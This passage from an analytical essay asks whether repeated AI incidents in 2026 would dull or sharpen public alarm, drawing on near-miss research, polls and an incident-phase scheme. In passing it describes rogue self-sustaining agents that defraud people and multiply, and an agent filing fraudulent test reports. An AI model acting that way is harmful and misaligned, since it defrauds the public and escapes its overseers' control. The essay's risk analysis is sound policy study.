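Later studies used more familiar hazards. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes experiments from 2011 on flood insurance and hurricane evacuation. Participants who had escaped a flood by luck chose less insurance than the others, and some chose none. Those who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as members of the public. Officials who had dealt with several small outbreaks might therefore become complacent as easily as voters.

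Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared three groups facing a hurricane. One group knew of an earlier near miss that had done no harm, another knew of one with obvious bad consequences, and the third knew of neither. The first group was the least likely to take precautions. Its members felt more optimistic, which helped explain their choices, though they were no more willing to take risks in general than the others.

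The evidence on whether near misses reassure or alarm people is mixed. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, calls the research "unequivocal" that they reassure people more often, but an experiment on computer security points the other way. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (2013), Rosoff, Cui and John found that people who recalled a near miss chose safer options than people who did not, at least when the choices were described in terms of what they stood to gain. In a second experiment, people who recalled losing data chose the safest options, and those who recalled a false alarm chose the least safe.

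All these experiments concern precautions that people take for themselves. Insurance costs money and evacuation is a nuisance, so people may welcome an excuse to avoid them. Telling a pollster that the government should regulate AI takes no money and little effort, so support for regulation might fall less than these results suggest.

### Resilience or luck

The same near miss can reassure or alarm people, depending on how they explain the lack of harm. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls a near miss "resilient" when people take it as proof that the system works, and "vulnerable" when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that seeing a near miss as resilient led people to underestimate the danger and take more risks. Details about the harm that nearly occurred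 can counteract this.

Dillon thinks near misses mainly change how bad people imagine a disaster would be, rather than how likely they think it is. In the rover experiment, both groups knew that the chance of failure was 40%. If the same happened with AI, a poll on the probability of a catastrophe could miss the effect, because people might give the same answer as before but care less about the risk.

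The WannaCry worm was a near miss that could have either reassured or alarmed people. It stopped spreading within a day because a researcher accidentally triggered its kill switch. Someone who knew only that it stopped quickly might have credited the internet's defenses, but anyone who knew why had good reason to install Microsoft's fix before the next worm.

After a small AI outbreak, the company or agency that ended it would describe a successful containment, while campaigners for stricter rules would say the world had been lucky. To judge between these accounts, people would need to know what had stopped the agents. If banks found and blocked their accounts, the same method might work again. If the agents all depended on one wallet and a programming error locked it, defenders would have learned little about stopping the next outbreak. An independent investigation that established what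 stopped the agents could do more to prevent false reassurance than a general warning about AI.

### False alarms

In a false alarm, unlike a near miss, the predicted danger never arrives. The alarm over Conficker's April 1 deadline was an example. An AI equivalent would be if a security company announced an outbreak and then discovered that ordinary criminals were behind it.

The evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings is mixed. *Behavioral Fatigue* cites reports that people stopped obeying evacuation orders for wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides after several false alarms. Some of this may be exhaustion rather than distrust, since evacuating is hard work, whereas reading another story about rogue agents takes little effort.

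In a 2009 study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. This is better evidence than a survey because it concerns actual deaths, but areas with more false alarms could also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

On the other side, Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left home for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached weeks later, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. Driving-simulator studies are also divided. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some in which false alarms made drivers ignore collision warnings and others in which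 they made little difference.

Failing to warn can be worse than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that experts later judged the 1976 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in Guadeloupe justified, although no major eruption followed, while officials who failed to warn people before the Nevado del Ruiz disaster in Colombia faced lasting criticism. The Guadeloupe evacuation did cause a bitter public quarrel among French scientists at the time. The paper also reports that people lose confidence fastest when they hear a warning as a yes-or-no prediction, and it recommends describing a raised level of risk instead, as fire-danger ratings do. Someone who warns that an AI outbreak will happen by next summer risks much more credibility than someone who says the risk has doubled.

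### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Americans were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. A poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. On October 8, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast in an AP-NORC survey.

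These results all came after the Hugging Face breach, so they cannot show by themselves whether it changed anyone's mind. The best evidence comes from two questions that the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". Opposition to a new data center in the respondent's own community rose from 65% to 72%, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

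The September poll covered 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the March poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between the two is:

√(3.5² + 3.5²) = about 5 points

The seven-point rise is therefore probably real, but Claims Journal links the backlash against data centers to electricity prices, which have nothing to do with rogue agents. The question about daily life is more relevant, and the answers to it barely changed over a summer of disclosures. This suggests that the disclosures did not strongly dull or sharpen public alarm, though people may not have thought of the Hugging Face breach as part of their daily lives.

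Quinnipiac gave no March figures for its questions about human survival and autonomous agents, which would be the most useful to compare. In a longer Pew Research Center series on general attitudes, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT rather than an accident. Concern stayed high as many more people started using AI, so familiarity doesn't seem to have reduced general concern.

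Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing so. Many people might therefore assume at first that a criminal was behind an outbreak.

### Concern is not the same as priority

People can worry about something without voting on it. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast. AI nevertheless came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for an organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. His organization would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. (The difference between this poll's 50% and AP-NORC's 64% doesn't show a rise in concern, because the polls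 did not use the same sample or necessarily the same wording.)

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal points out that it is unclear which goal people would put first.

AI became an important issue in the midterm elections, largely because of data centers and jobs. An outbreak might therefore matter politically even if few voters ranked rogue agents as a priority, because it would give people who already disliked AI another argument against it.

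### Whether attention fell with each disclosure

A direct test of the inoculation argument would compare the number of news stories and internet searches that followed each disclosure of 2026, from OpenAI's admission in July through the German wiki and the Medicare breach to the four cases announced in October. The test would have to account for how serious each case was. If an agent that filed fraudulent test reports got less coverage than the Hugging Face breach, the reason could be that the case was less serious, rather than that the public had grown used to such incidents.

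Congress's interest in AI bills is a rough proxy for public alarm. It faded over the summer break and revived in mid-September, which looks more like an interruption than a steady decline. But new warnings from experts helped revive it, so the incidents alone might not have done so.

Repetition can also reduce attention by making companies less likely to disclose new incidents. If other companies kept quiet about incidents that resembled earlier ones, as OpenAI did with the wiki, the public would hear less about them even if it were still just as interested.

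The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI, gives another hint. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 565 reports on 75 incidents with self-driving cars, or about 7.5 per incident, and 1,114 reports on 296 incidents with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), or about 3.8 per incident. Reporters may have grown used to deepfakes, but a car crash is also easier to cover because it has a location, a named company and often a police investigation.

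News coverage is a poor guide to the amount of harm. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together.

### When an AI harm becomes endemic

A disease is endemic when it persists in a population at a fairly steady level. Abraham and colleagues propose that expert panels classify each type of AI incident by phase, as health agencies do with epidemics. The table applies their six phases to the quiet outbreak.

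| Phase | Pattern of incidents | Example with fraudulent agents |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed any | The position in early December 2026 |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic, at a very low rate | Investigators find a few agents |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Growing faster than use of the technology | The number of agents doubles every three days |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Steady at a high rate despite any controls | Agents defraud 500,000 people every month |
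| Endemic and mitigated | Continuing at a lower rate, with less harm | Banks cut the number of victims to 100,000 |
| Rare and mitigated | Infrequent and mild | Hosts quickly remove the occasional agent |

The fourth phase is the closest to normalization, since the proposal says that is when harm "becomes a routine feature of the system". But the phases describe incidents rather than attitudes, so people might be more used to fraud by agents in the fifth phase, after banks had made it tolerable, as email filters did with spam.

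Declaring a harm endemic can even revive interest in it. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran an article on industrial-scale deepfake fraud that described the post as a study.

Abraham and colleagues applied the scheme to both kinds of incident. After fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, reports of self-driving incidents rose sharply and returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. Uber suspended its tests, and regulators knew which companies to contact. Reports of deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of the data. No company controlled the deepfake software, which people had copied thousands of times. Agents running on open weights would be much more like deepfakes in this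 respect.

The deepfake result depends on some doubtful choices. The researchers link the change in March 2022 to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023. The researchers' own six-phase rules would make the later period "endemic and mitigated", but they labelled it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced deepfakes overall. Their finding that the harm persisted is better supported than the explanation or the label.

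A panel would have particular trouble with self-sustaining agents because the phases use a rate, such as incidents per mile driven, to separate growing danger from growing use. Suppose rogue agents defraud 500,000 people a month while the number of legitimate AI agents rises from 10 million to 20 million. The rate would fall from 50 victims per thousand legitimate agents to 25, and the panel might conclude that controls were working, even though just as many people would be losing money and the rogue agents could still multiply. An estimate of how many rogue agents were running would be a better basis for choosing a phase.
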